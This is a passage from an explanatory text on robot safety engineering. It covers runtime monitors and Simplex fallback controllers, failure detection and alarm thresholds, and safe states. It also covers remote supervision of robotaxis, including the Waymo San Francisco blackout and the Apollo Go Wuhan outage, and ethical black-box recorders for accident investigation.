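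A monitor can't check a condition such as "dry indoor floors" until somebody turns it into a quantity the robot can measure. For a courier robot, the translation might look like this:

| Condition | What the robot measures | Response near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, level floor | Wheel slip, and how quickly it slows each time it brakes | Lower the top speed |
| Clear view ahead | Distance to the nearest blind corner | Slow down until it can stop within the visible distance |
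| Approved wards only | Position on the map, and how certain that position is | Stop before the boundary |
| Load below the maximum | Weight on the shelf | Stay at the loading point |

Halving the robot's speed cuts the distance at which it needs to react from 4.3 metres to 2.1. Some conditions can't be sensed, such as whether the person ahead has dementia and might step into the robot's path. On a ward where that is likely, the limit has to be set as if it were true.

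### Handing over to a simpler controller

The software that steers a modern robot is often a neural network too complex for engineers to verify in every situation. The usual remedy is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to 2001 work by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Aerospace engineers call the same pattern runtime assurance.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three components: a high-performance controller that performs the task but isn't guaranteed to be safe, a safe controller that performs simple manoeuvres such as halting, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Engineers first used this architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running, so it suits robots that receive regular software updates.

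*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller needs only a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It doesn't have to be able to do the robot's job. A courier robot's safe controller, for example, might only brake in a straight line, which engineers can verify thoroughly.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller can bring the robot to a safe state without crossing a limit. A state here includes the robot's position and speed and the people nearby. Let N be the set of all states the robot could be in by the next check. The rule is:

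if N lies entirely inside R, the complex controller stays in charge

if any part of N lies outside R, the safe controller takes over now

For the courier robot and the approaching pedestrian, R contains every gap of at least 4.3 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the gap can shrink by 0.3 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the safe controller at 4.6 metres. If it waited until the gap fell below 4.3 metres, the safe controller could no longer keep the pedestrian safe.

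A robot that followed this rule strictly would brake for almost everyone who walked towards it in a corridor. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the complex controller has more freedom when engineers can certify a larger region for the safe controller. Brakes twice as strong would cut the courier's 4.3 metres to 2.6, but they might spill the samples. Jäger and colleagues instead give a mobile robot several safe controllers and work out the region for the current context as the robot drives.

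The monitor also needs to be partly independent of the controller it checks. If both rely on a camera that can't detect glass, both will miss a glass door. A second copy of the same software doesn't help, since it has the same faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different types of sensor. For a courier robot, an ultrasonic sensor or a bumper would be enough.

Nobody can write down R by hand for a two-legged robot. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimated it for the Unitree G1, a humanoid whose state they describe with 69 numbers, in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. They ran their safe controller, a balancing program, in simulation from many starting states and trained a neural network to predict whether the robot would return to a still, upright pose within three seconds. Another program pushed the simulated robot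 into unfamiliar states to widen the training data. The monitor switches to balancing when the predicted recovery is poor or the state is still unfamiliar.

In simulated walks with the hardest pushes, 12.2% of robots fell without the monitor and 8.9% with it. When Feng and colleagues degraded the walking controller with noise and sensor blackouts, the monitor reduced falls from 47.8% to 20.8%. The balancing program took over in about 95% of those degraded walks, so the robots often stayed upright by abandoning their task. Under the hardest pushes, the monitor's confident predictions of a fall came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be long enough for software to soften the fall, but not for a person to intervene.

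Feng and colleagues also demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 but reported no failure rates. Their R is a learned estimate, so it lacks the guarantee that makes Simplex attractive for simpler machines.

### Monitoring a learned controller

A learned controller can fail without approaching any limit that an engineer has specified. For example, it may pick up the wrong bottle or push a door that opens the other way. Researchers have therefore built monitors that look for signs of trouble in the controller itself, and most use one or more of three signals.

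One signal is unfamiliar input. The controller's network turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure how far the current features lie from those in the training data:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current features, μ is their average in training, and Σ describes how they varied together. Dividing by that variation means that a small change in a normally steady feature counts for more than a large change in a variable one.

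But unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a simulated pair of mobile robots tried to close boxes of sizes not used in training. The controller succeeded in 41% of the trials, but three detectors that flag unfamiliar situations raised a false alarm in every successful trial.

Agia and colleagues instead looked for inconsistent plans. Controllers of this kind plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, and plan again, so each plan overlaps with the next. A robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep switching between the two. Their monitor measures how much successive plans differ where they overlap and adds up the differences over the whole task. Seligmann and colleagues use a version that needs less computation and also takes speed into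 account, because the same mismatch matters more during slow, precise movements.

Checking for consistency misses a robot that is consistently wrong, such as one that stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Agia and colleagues checked whether the robot was making progress. They gave GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, a description of the task and a video of the robot so far, and asked whether the robot was failing. When given only a single image instead of the video, the model classified every run as a failure. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough to catch a stalled robot but too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

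Agia and colleagues then tested the two methods on a real robot pushing a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs. The consistency check caught eight failures and the progress check caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Seligmann and colleagues also found that combining their two signals was more dependable than using either alone in six real-world tasks.

More recent experiments have used more demanding robots. For *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on simulated joint and motion readings from a G1 and set its thresholds with three one-minute runs on the real robot. They then subjected the robot to pushes, collisions, extra loads, motor failures and other faults. The monitor caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. An older type of detector caught 18 abnormal runs and raised two false alarms.

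In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Their software learns how the camera view normally changes after each command and raises an alarm when the view changes differently. On the real robot, which pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt, the software caught 76 of 80 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 successful runs. Across the real and simulated tasks, it caught 96% of failures through a camera on the robot's wrist but only 46% through a fixed camera. A hospital that mounted the camera elsewhere could therefore not expect the same results.

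Huang and colleagues induced most of the failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open. Their monitor, using the wrist camera, caught 98.7% of the induced failures but only 87.8% of those that arose naturally. Monitors tested mainly on staged faults may therefore do worse in service than in tests. The alarm came, on average, about a second after the failure began. For the courier robot and the pedestrian, one more second would mean three more metres, so a monitor like this can supplement a distance check but not replace it.

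A monitor also has to lead to a useful response. In real packing trials, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them by itself.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Researchers need plenty of failures to test a monitor, so they arrange for them to be common. In service, real hazards are rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Take 1,000 hours of robot operation containing one real hazard, and a monitor that catches 95% of hazards and raises two false alarms per 100 hours:

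expected true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

expected false alarms: 1,000 × 2 ÷ 100 = 20

The monitor raises about 20 false alarms for each true one. A hundred robots that each work ten hours a day would produce 20 false alarms daily. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong are likely to respond more slowly, or to ask an engineer to make the monitor less sensitive.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are real:

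share = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the proportion of runs that fail, TPR is the proportion of failures that trigger an alarm, and FPR is the proportion of successful runs that trigger one. In the chair experiment, half the runs failed, so ten of the eleven alarms were real. If the same controller failed only once in 1,000 runs and TPR and FPR stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

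Most monitors produce a score, and an engineer has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Huang and colleagues recorded 19 successful runs of each task and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If a new successful run is like the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the false-alarm rate should be at most 5% per run. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 this way, they would need 999 successful runs of each task. A short test can't establish such a low rate either, because even with no false alarms in 40 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

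This method needs no recorded failures, but it doesn't limit the number of missed hazards. Podolinsky and colleagues use recorded failures as well, and look for a threshold that meets targets for both false alarms and failures caught in time. If none does, their method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests depending on the target. The operator then knows before deployment that the monitor can't do what is needed. On tasks new to the monitor, the thresholds they did find met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of tests, so an operator who gives a robot a new job should have the threshold checked again.

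The right threshold also depends on the response. If p is the probability that the danger is real, responding is worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless response

A robot can slow down for a few seconds on weak evidence of danger, because even twenty needless slowdowns in 1,000 hours would hardly bother anyone. An emergency stop needs stronger evidence, and making a humanoid drop to the floor needs stronger evidence still.

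Needless stops are a more serious problem if stopping is itself dangerous. In the example above, the robot stops about 21 times to prevent 0.95 accidents. If more than about one stop in 22 caused an equally serious accident, people would be safer without the monitor.

### Choosing a safe state

For a slow robot in a wide corridor, standing still is usually a safe state. In other places it may not be.

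Suppose a driverless car stops in a live lane where traffic moves at 100 kilometres per hour. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 106 metres to stop. If a bend hides the car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve. Pulling onto the shoulder would be better, provided the car's sensors and steering still work and nobody is in the way. This manoeuvre can also injure people, as when the San Francisco taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

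A courier robot that stops in a fire route may do no harm until the alarm sounds. Designers can connect the robot to the building's alarm so that it leaves the route, but that won't work if its wheels have failed. Brakes that lock when the power fails keep the robot from rolling down a ramp, but they also prevent a porter from pushing it aside. The porter can still move it if it has a manual brake release and the porter knows where the release is.

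Cutting a humanoid's power can make it fall, so the designer can instead have the robot freeze its arms and crouch while the leg motors keep working. If a leg motor has failed, a controlled fall away from people may be the best option left. The responses in Munn and colleagues' tests included a safe stop, a controlled fall and a recovery movement.

| Response | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
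| Slow down | The danger is uncertain or some way off | The hazard is too close, or the slow robot obstructs traffic |
| Stop in place | Wide corridors, low speeds | Blocks an exit or a live lane |
| Move out of the way, then stop | Roads, fire routes | Needs working sensors and steering, and may hit someone on the way |
| Keep balancing or crouch | Humanoids with healthy leg motors | Needs power, and the robot may still fall if somebody pushes it |
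| Controlled fall | A humanoid that can't recover its balance | Someone may be underneath |
| Cut the power | Stable machines, or someone trapped by a moving arm | A humanoid falls, and an arm without brakes drops its load |

No single response works everywhere, so the designer should rank the possible responses for each place and type of fault. A courier robot in a fire route could first try to reach a waiting bay, and stop against the wall if it can't. It should choose while both are still possible.

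Some researchers have robots work out a response on the spot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that uses large AI models to generate fallback plans and accepts a plan if it does not come close to a known failure. This is more flexible than a fixed list of responses, but the test can't rule out failures nobody has seen yet. A sensible compromise would be to have the verified controller slow or stop the robot first, and use the large models only to choose where it goes next.

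The designer also has to decide when the complex controller may take over again. If the courier robot set off as soon as the gap exceeded 4.6 metres, it could start and stop repeatedly while a visitor stood about that far away. It could instead wait until the gap has stayed above six metres for three seconds.

A safe state may not stay safe for long. A crouching humanoid uses up its battery, and a car on the shoulder is still exposed to traffic. The designer therefore needs to know how long the robot can wait, and whether a remote supervisor or someone nearby can deal with it in that time.

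## Supervising robots remotely

A robot that has reached a safe state still needs somebody to get it moving again. A porter can push a courier robot out of a doorway, but a driverless car that stops at a junction at night may have nobody nearby who can help. Its company then relies on a remote supervisor, who could be in another city or country.

### Driving, advising and stopping

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a network while watching live video. Delay makes this dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the connection delays of several American companies. At Motional, information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the staff and 80 milliseconds to travel back. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, but suppose someone drove a car over that connection at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres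 per second. Before the car responded to anything on the road, it would travel:

13.9 × (0.3 + 0.08) = 5.3 m

The driver's own reaction time would add to that. At 16 kilometres per hour, the vehicle travels only 1.7 metres during the delay, so remote driving is easiest to justify at very low speeds.

Remote advice leaves the driving to the robot. The robot asks a question or proposes a plan, a person answers, and the robot decides whether to act on the answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Markey that its lorries follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, they carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

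Some supervisors can only stop a robot, start it or send it to a safe place, which is roughly the supervisory function in EU machinery law. This limited control would suit a hospital's courier robots.

| | Remote driving | Remote advice | Stop, start, move to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Continuous video with a short, steady delay | Some delay is tolerable if the robot can wait safely | Little data, but the order to stop must get through |
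| View | Live and all round, with a good sense of speed and distance | The scene and the robot's proposed plan | The robot's position, condition and surroundings |
| Training | Driving skill, and practice with the delay | Local rules, and what the robot tends to get wrong | When to stop the robot, and what happens if it stops there |
| Who is in control | The person, within any limits set on board | The robot controls its movement, but the person may settle the question | The robot, until the person intervenes |

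Companies stress that their vehicles can reject bad advice, which does protect against some mistakes. If an adviser suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But a car requests help when its software can't confidently resolve a situation, so it is poorly equipped to check the answer. Markey's office cites a case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The car was driving itself but had relied on incorrect information from a remote adviser.

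### How many supervisors a fleet needs

Suppose 100 robots each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes three minutes to handle.

requests per hour: 100 ÷ 2 = 50

supervisors busy on average: 50 × 3 ÷ 60 = 2.5

Three supervisors might seem to be enough. But requests sometimes arrive close together, and then some robots have to wait. Call centres estimate how many callers will wait with a formula called Erlang C. With a as the average number of busy supervisors and c as the number on duty:

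B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

share of requests that wait = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B)

For a = 2.5 and c = 5, this gives 1.63 ÷ (10.86 + 1.63), or about 13%.

| Supervisors on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 32% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 13% | 72 seconds |
| 6 | 5% | 51 seconds |

Keeping five people on duty around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week. That is 24 people working 35 hours each, before holidays and sickness.

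The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary in a particular way around the three-minute average (an exponential distribution), that any supervisor can take any request, and that robots wait until someone answers. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because one event can affect every robot in an area. If all 100 robots ask at once, five supervisors will need:

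100 × 3 ÷ 5 = 60 minutes

The average robot waits almost half an hour, and the queue lasts longer if robots that have already had help ask again. To clear it in five minutes, the company would need 60 supervisors, though only two or three would be busy at any moment on an ordinary day. Few companies would pay for that, but they can design robots that ask for help less often, let one answer apply to many robots, or keep waiting robots out of people's way.

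### Waymo in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote adviser to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. A car that had just received an answer could reach another dark signal at the next junction and ask again.

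Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

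In its account of a city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area, so the figure almost certainly counts stops rather than individual cars. The SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's filing.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline largely supports him, since the first lights had failed five hours before the requests piled up. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power.

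The design of the cars contributed too, because a car waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction is not in a safe state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants a minimum standard for a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a driverless car's safe state. He questions whether a car that simply pauses until someone answers should count as highly automated.

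Waymo has since made two changes to deal with the surge. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. One decision can replace hundreds of separate answers. The drawback is that people check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark junctions. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, and they may well have become unnecessary. But the company has declined to disclose how often human input changes a car's plan, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes the confirmations used to catch.

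According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Automotive Fleet reports that California adopted rules in April 2026 requiring companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. To meet that limit reliably, a company will need enough staff for a citywide emergency.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan

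On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

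Passengers struggled to reach anyone. AP reported that one saw a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Another told Jiemian News that his car had stopped on an elevated section of a ring road (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Customer service did not answer his calls, and about half an hour passed before he received an automated message citing a "network issue". His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

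More supervisors might have made little difference. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) attributes the stop to a fault in the company's cloud system. If that is right, the same fault may have stopped the cars and cut them off from the people who could have helped. Shanghai Municipal Government (2024) rules require companies running driverless cars to have remote monitoring and licensed staff who can take control. Such staff are useful in many emergencies, but they can't control a car that has lost its connection, so the car needs to be able to get out of traffic without them.

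The authorities responded on a much larger scale than in San Francisco. They suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new licences nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Three ministries met, and Wang and Woo reported for Reuters that local governments had to inspect their own road tests and correct any problems. The national review ended in late June, and The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that some cities were granting permits again.

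Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan by early August. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that passengers in one district could get a car, while those in another waited a long time and couldn't. Baidu had still not published the cause or its corrections, although a Wuhan transport official had promised in April that the findings would become public. Other companies can copy Waymo's alert for a surge in requests, but Baidu has given them nothing similar to learn from.

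### What companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies. The companies' letters and later answers to his office contain more detail than the industry had previously made public.

| Company | Where remote staff work | What they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
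| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve plans or suggest paths | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
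| Zoox | United States | Assess scenes and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's letter describes the widest powers. Tesla staff can take direct control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour if it is stationary or nearly so and other remedies have failed. This lets them move the car out of danger without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, and told Markey that nobody had used it outside training. Anyone who broke into a remote command channel could misuse its powers, so the channel must be secure.

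Waymo had about 70 advisers on duty worldwide at any time, and roughly half of its advisers work in the Philippines. It treats the ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but the same letter gives a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is at least 43 cars per adviser on duty, or somewhat fewer counting only the cars on the road. A typical exchange lasts seconds, so 70 advisers could be ample on a normal day.

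Markey's office criticises Waymo for using overseas staff, partly because their connection is slower. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a stationary car waits several seconds for an answer. The office also objects that these advisers don't need an American driving licence. This objection is stronger, because an adviser who doesn't know a local rule can give a wrong answer. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules, retrains all its advisers every six months, and has staff in the United States handle the most complex emergencies.

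None of the seven companies would say how often its staff intervene. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, arguing that companies keep quiet because the numbers would show how limited their systems are. Waymo says a raw count would mislead because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to publishing only the raw count, but companies could also publish the number of requests per thousand miles in which a person's answer changed what the vehicle did.

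Percentages can also mislead. Motional reported in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Its cars have probably become better at handling these obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the cars ask for help less often overall.

### Can people stay alert?

An adviser who answers a robot's requests for help doesn't have to notice trouble, because the robot reports it. It is much harder to watch a robot that usually works and catch the rare mistake it doesn't detect.

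In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator sat behind the wheel and could brake without any network delay. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

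The board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seems reliable. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It could have reviewed recordings of its operators but rarely did.

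Keeping supervisors off their phones doesn't solve the whole problem, because people can watch a failure happen and still not prevent a crash. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Reminders kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of them crashed while looking at it. A camera that checks whether remote supervisors are looking at their screens wouldn't detect this problem.

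Results with several robots are more encouraging when the robots ask for help at the right moments. Ryan Hoque and colleagues tested such a method in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), with ten people who each supervised three robots while doing another task that needed concentration. The robots asked for help when their situation was unfamiliar or risky. Compared with the next best method, this improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80%. Ten people are too few to give precise figures, and the method still depends on robots recognising when they need help.

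Julie Adams and colleagues studied a much larger group in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). During American military field exercises, they used body sensors to estimate the workload of a commander directing more than 100 drones and ground robots. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. This shows that a trained person can direct many robots that work as a group, but not that one person could watch for pedestrians around 100 separate delivery robots.

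None of these experiments reproduced a long night shift in which almost nothing happens. In the staffing example, five supervisors are each busy about half the time, which leaves room for breaks without much boredom. If the company hired 60 to prepare for a surge, each would be busy about 4% of the time and might be slow to respond when the surge came.

Companies manage fatigue in different ways. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks, and lets staff report fatigue without punishment. Its staff respond to alerts and don't have to watch continuously, but an unusual request is harder to handle in the twelfth hour of a night shift. No federal standard governs either arrangement.

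### Control or blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her argument is a reason to be suspicious of the reassurance many people take from knowing that a human is in the loop.

The legal outcome in Tempe fits her argument fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator did bear some responsibility, because she could have braked, and if she had been watching the road, she might have prevented the death or made the impact less severe.

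According to Ashby's theory, a controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a model of the system and knowledge of its present state. If a company makes people responsible for preventing accidents without giving them all four, they mostly serve to take the blame rather than to control the robots. The operator in Tempe had the means to stop the car but wasn't watching the road. The adviser in the school bus case gave the car incorrect information about the scene. In Wuhan, staff may have had no working means of moving the cars.

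A supervisor who answers a question from a stationary robot can have all four and enough time to use them. Someone who has to spot a hazard the robot missed and act within a second usually can't, especially from a distance. A company should therefore give its remote staff only decisions that can wait. If a robot can't avoid collisions at a site without a remote person watching, it isn't ready to work there.

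Operators can test these arrangements before an emergency. A hospital could disconnect its courier robots from the network on a quiet evening and see where they stop. It could then have them all send help requests at once and time the replies.

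## Recording events and investigating accidents

If a robot hurts somebody while a remote supervisor is watching, the supervisor can describe what appeared on the screen. An investigator also needs to know what was happening inside the robot, and can find out only if the robot was recording it.

Suppose a courier robot runs over a visitor's foot beside a hospital lift. The investigator will have six questions:

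| Question | Useful record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the robot sense? | Camera images, distance readings | A trolley hid the foot |
| What did it infer? | Detected objects and their labels | The software took the foot for part of the floor |
| What did it choose? | Decisions, with reasons | The planner calculated that there was room to pass |
| What did it do? | Motor commands and actual movement | The software ordered a stop, but the brakes failed |
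| Which software was it running? | Version numbers, update times | Other robots may have the same fault |
| What did people do? | Remote commands, button presses, witness accounts | A supervisor had just ordered the robot forward |

Most robots keep debugging logs, which engineers use to find software faults, but these logs are often inadequate for investigating accidents. Engineers log the faults they expect, and may switch off detailed logging to save space. A restart can erase the log, and a sudden loss of power can destroy the last few seconds of data before they reach permanent storage. The surviving entries may make sense only to the team that wrote the code.

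### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously log sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who was responsible. They also predicted that the public would be unlikely to trust robots without it. This second argument is weaker. Passengers probably trust aircraft because crashes are rare, and flight recorders contribute to that trust indirectly.

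Sensor and motor data can show that a robot turned left without showing why, so investigators also need a record of its internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes this point about robots with built-in ethical rules, arguing that an investigator would need the robot's sequence of reasoning just before the accident.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard, which anyone may use for free. It has three types of record:

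| Record | Number | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name and manufacturer, a responsible person's contact details, recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number, operator |
| Data data | One | Number of records stored, position of the next one, dates and times of the oldest and newest | Manufacturer's own fields |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Time on the robot's clock | Motor commands and actual positions; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following, motion and temperature readings; sound clips; still images; text commands and replies; decisions with reasons; Wi-Fi status; manufacturer's own fields |

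Every record also has a date, a time, its size and a checksum. In the draft's example, from a small wheeled robot, two of eight infrared sensors give higher readings than the rest, and the decision field contains a code for turning left with the reason "obstacle detected". The record also gives the angles of both wheels, so an investigator can check whether the robot's sensor readings, decision and movement agree. Storing a motor's actual position as well as the command sent to it helps investigators distinguish bad decisions from mechanical failures.

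By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It stores commands from people as they arrive. A courier robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 metres between sensor records and 15 metres between images. An emergency stop from that speed takes 1.8 seconds, so the whole stop could fall between two sensor records. Designers of such a robot should choose much shorter intervals.

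When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not disturb the robot. The checksum, a short code calculated from a record's contents, reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only 32 bits. The checksum offers little protection against tampering because it is non-cryptographic, and anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one. A hospital worried about tampering could have a third party store a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's file.

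A larger weakness is that almost all the useful fields are optional. Each robot data record must give the time on the robot's clock, but it need not contain anything about what the robot sensed, decided or did. The robot's version number is also optional. Because there is only one meta data record, there is no obvious place for a history of updates, although European machinery law will require a separate log of safety software. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) acknowledged that the draft was incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and invited comments.

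A modern aircraft recorder stores more than 1,000 measurements and, according to *Robot Accident Investigation*, typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, compared with as little as 30 seconds for a car's event data recorder. UN rules also require cars with automated lane keeping to log events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. This log helps to establish whether a person or the software was driving, but not why the software steered as it did. McKendrick (2022) reported in *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?* that the NTSB, which also investigates American air crashes, was pressing manufacturers to put standardised recorders in automated vehicles.

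### How much to store

A courier robot working ten hours (36,000 seconds) a day could store either a 200-byte record every second or continuous video from one camera at 5 megabits per second.

small records: 200 bytes × 36,000 = 7.2 MB

video: 5 Mbit/s ÷ 8 × 36,000 = 22.5 GB

The video takes up more than 3,000 times as much space as the small records. A 64 GB memory card would hold the small records from 24 years of daily work, but less than three days of video.

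If the hospital keeps only the small records, the investigator of the accident by the lift might learn that the robot was moving at 0.8 metres per second, that its software had classified the path as clear, and that a jolt followed. They could not tell whether the foot was in plain view or the visitor had stepped backwards at the last moment. The small records contain the software's interpretation of the scene, so a person it failed to detect will not be in them.

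Still images are a compromise between storage and detail. One image every ten seconds takes up 1.1 GB a day at 307,200 bytes per image, the size in the draft standard's example, or about twice that in the draft's text format. But at that interval, the last image before an accident may have been taken eight seconds earlier and show only an empty corridor.

Many designers would save video only around important events. The robot keeps the last 30 seconds of video in a temporary buffer. When an event triggers a recording, the robot saves those 30 seconds and the next 30.

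one clip: 5 Mbit/s ÷ 8 × 60 = 37.5 MB

20 clips a day: 750 MB

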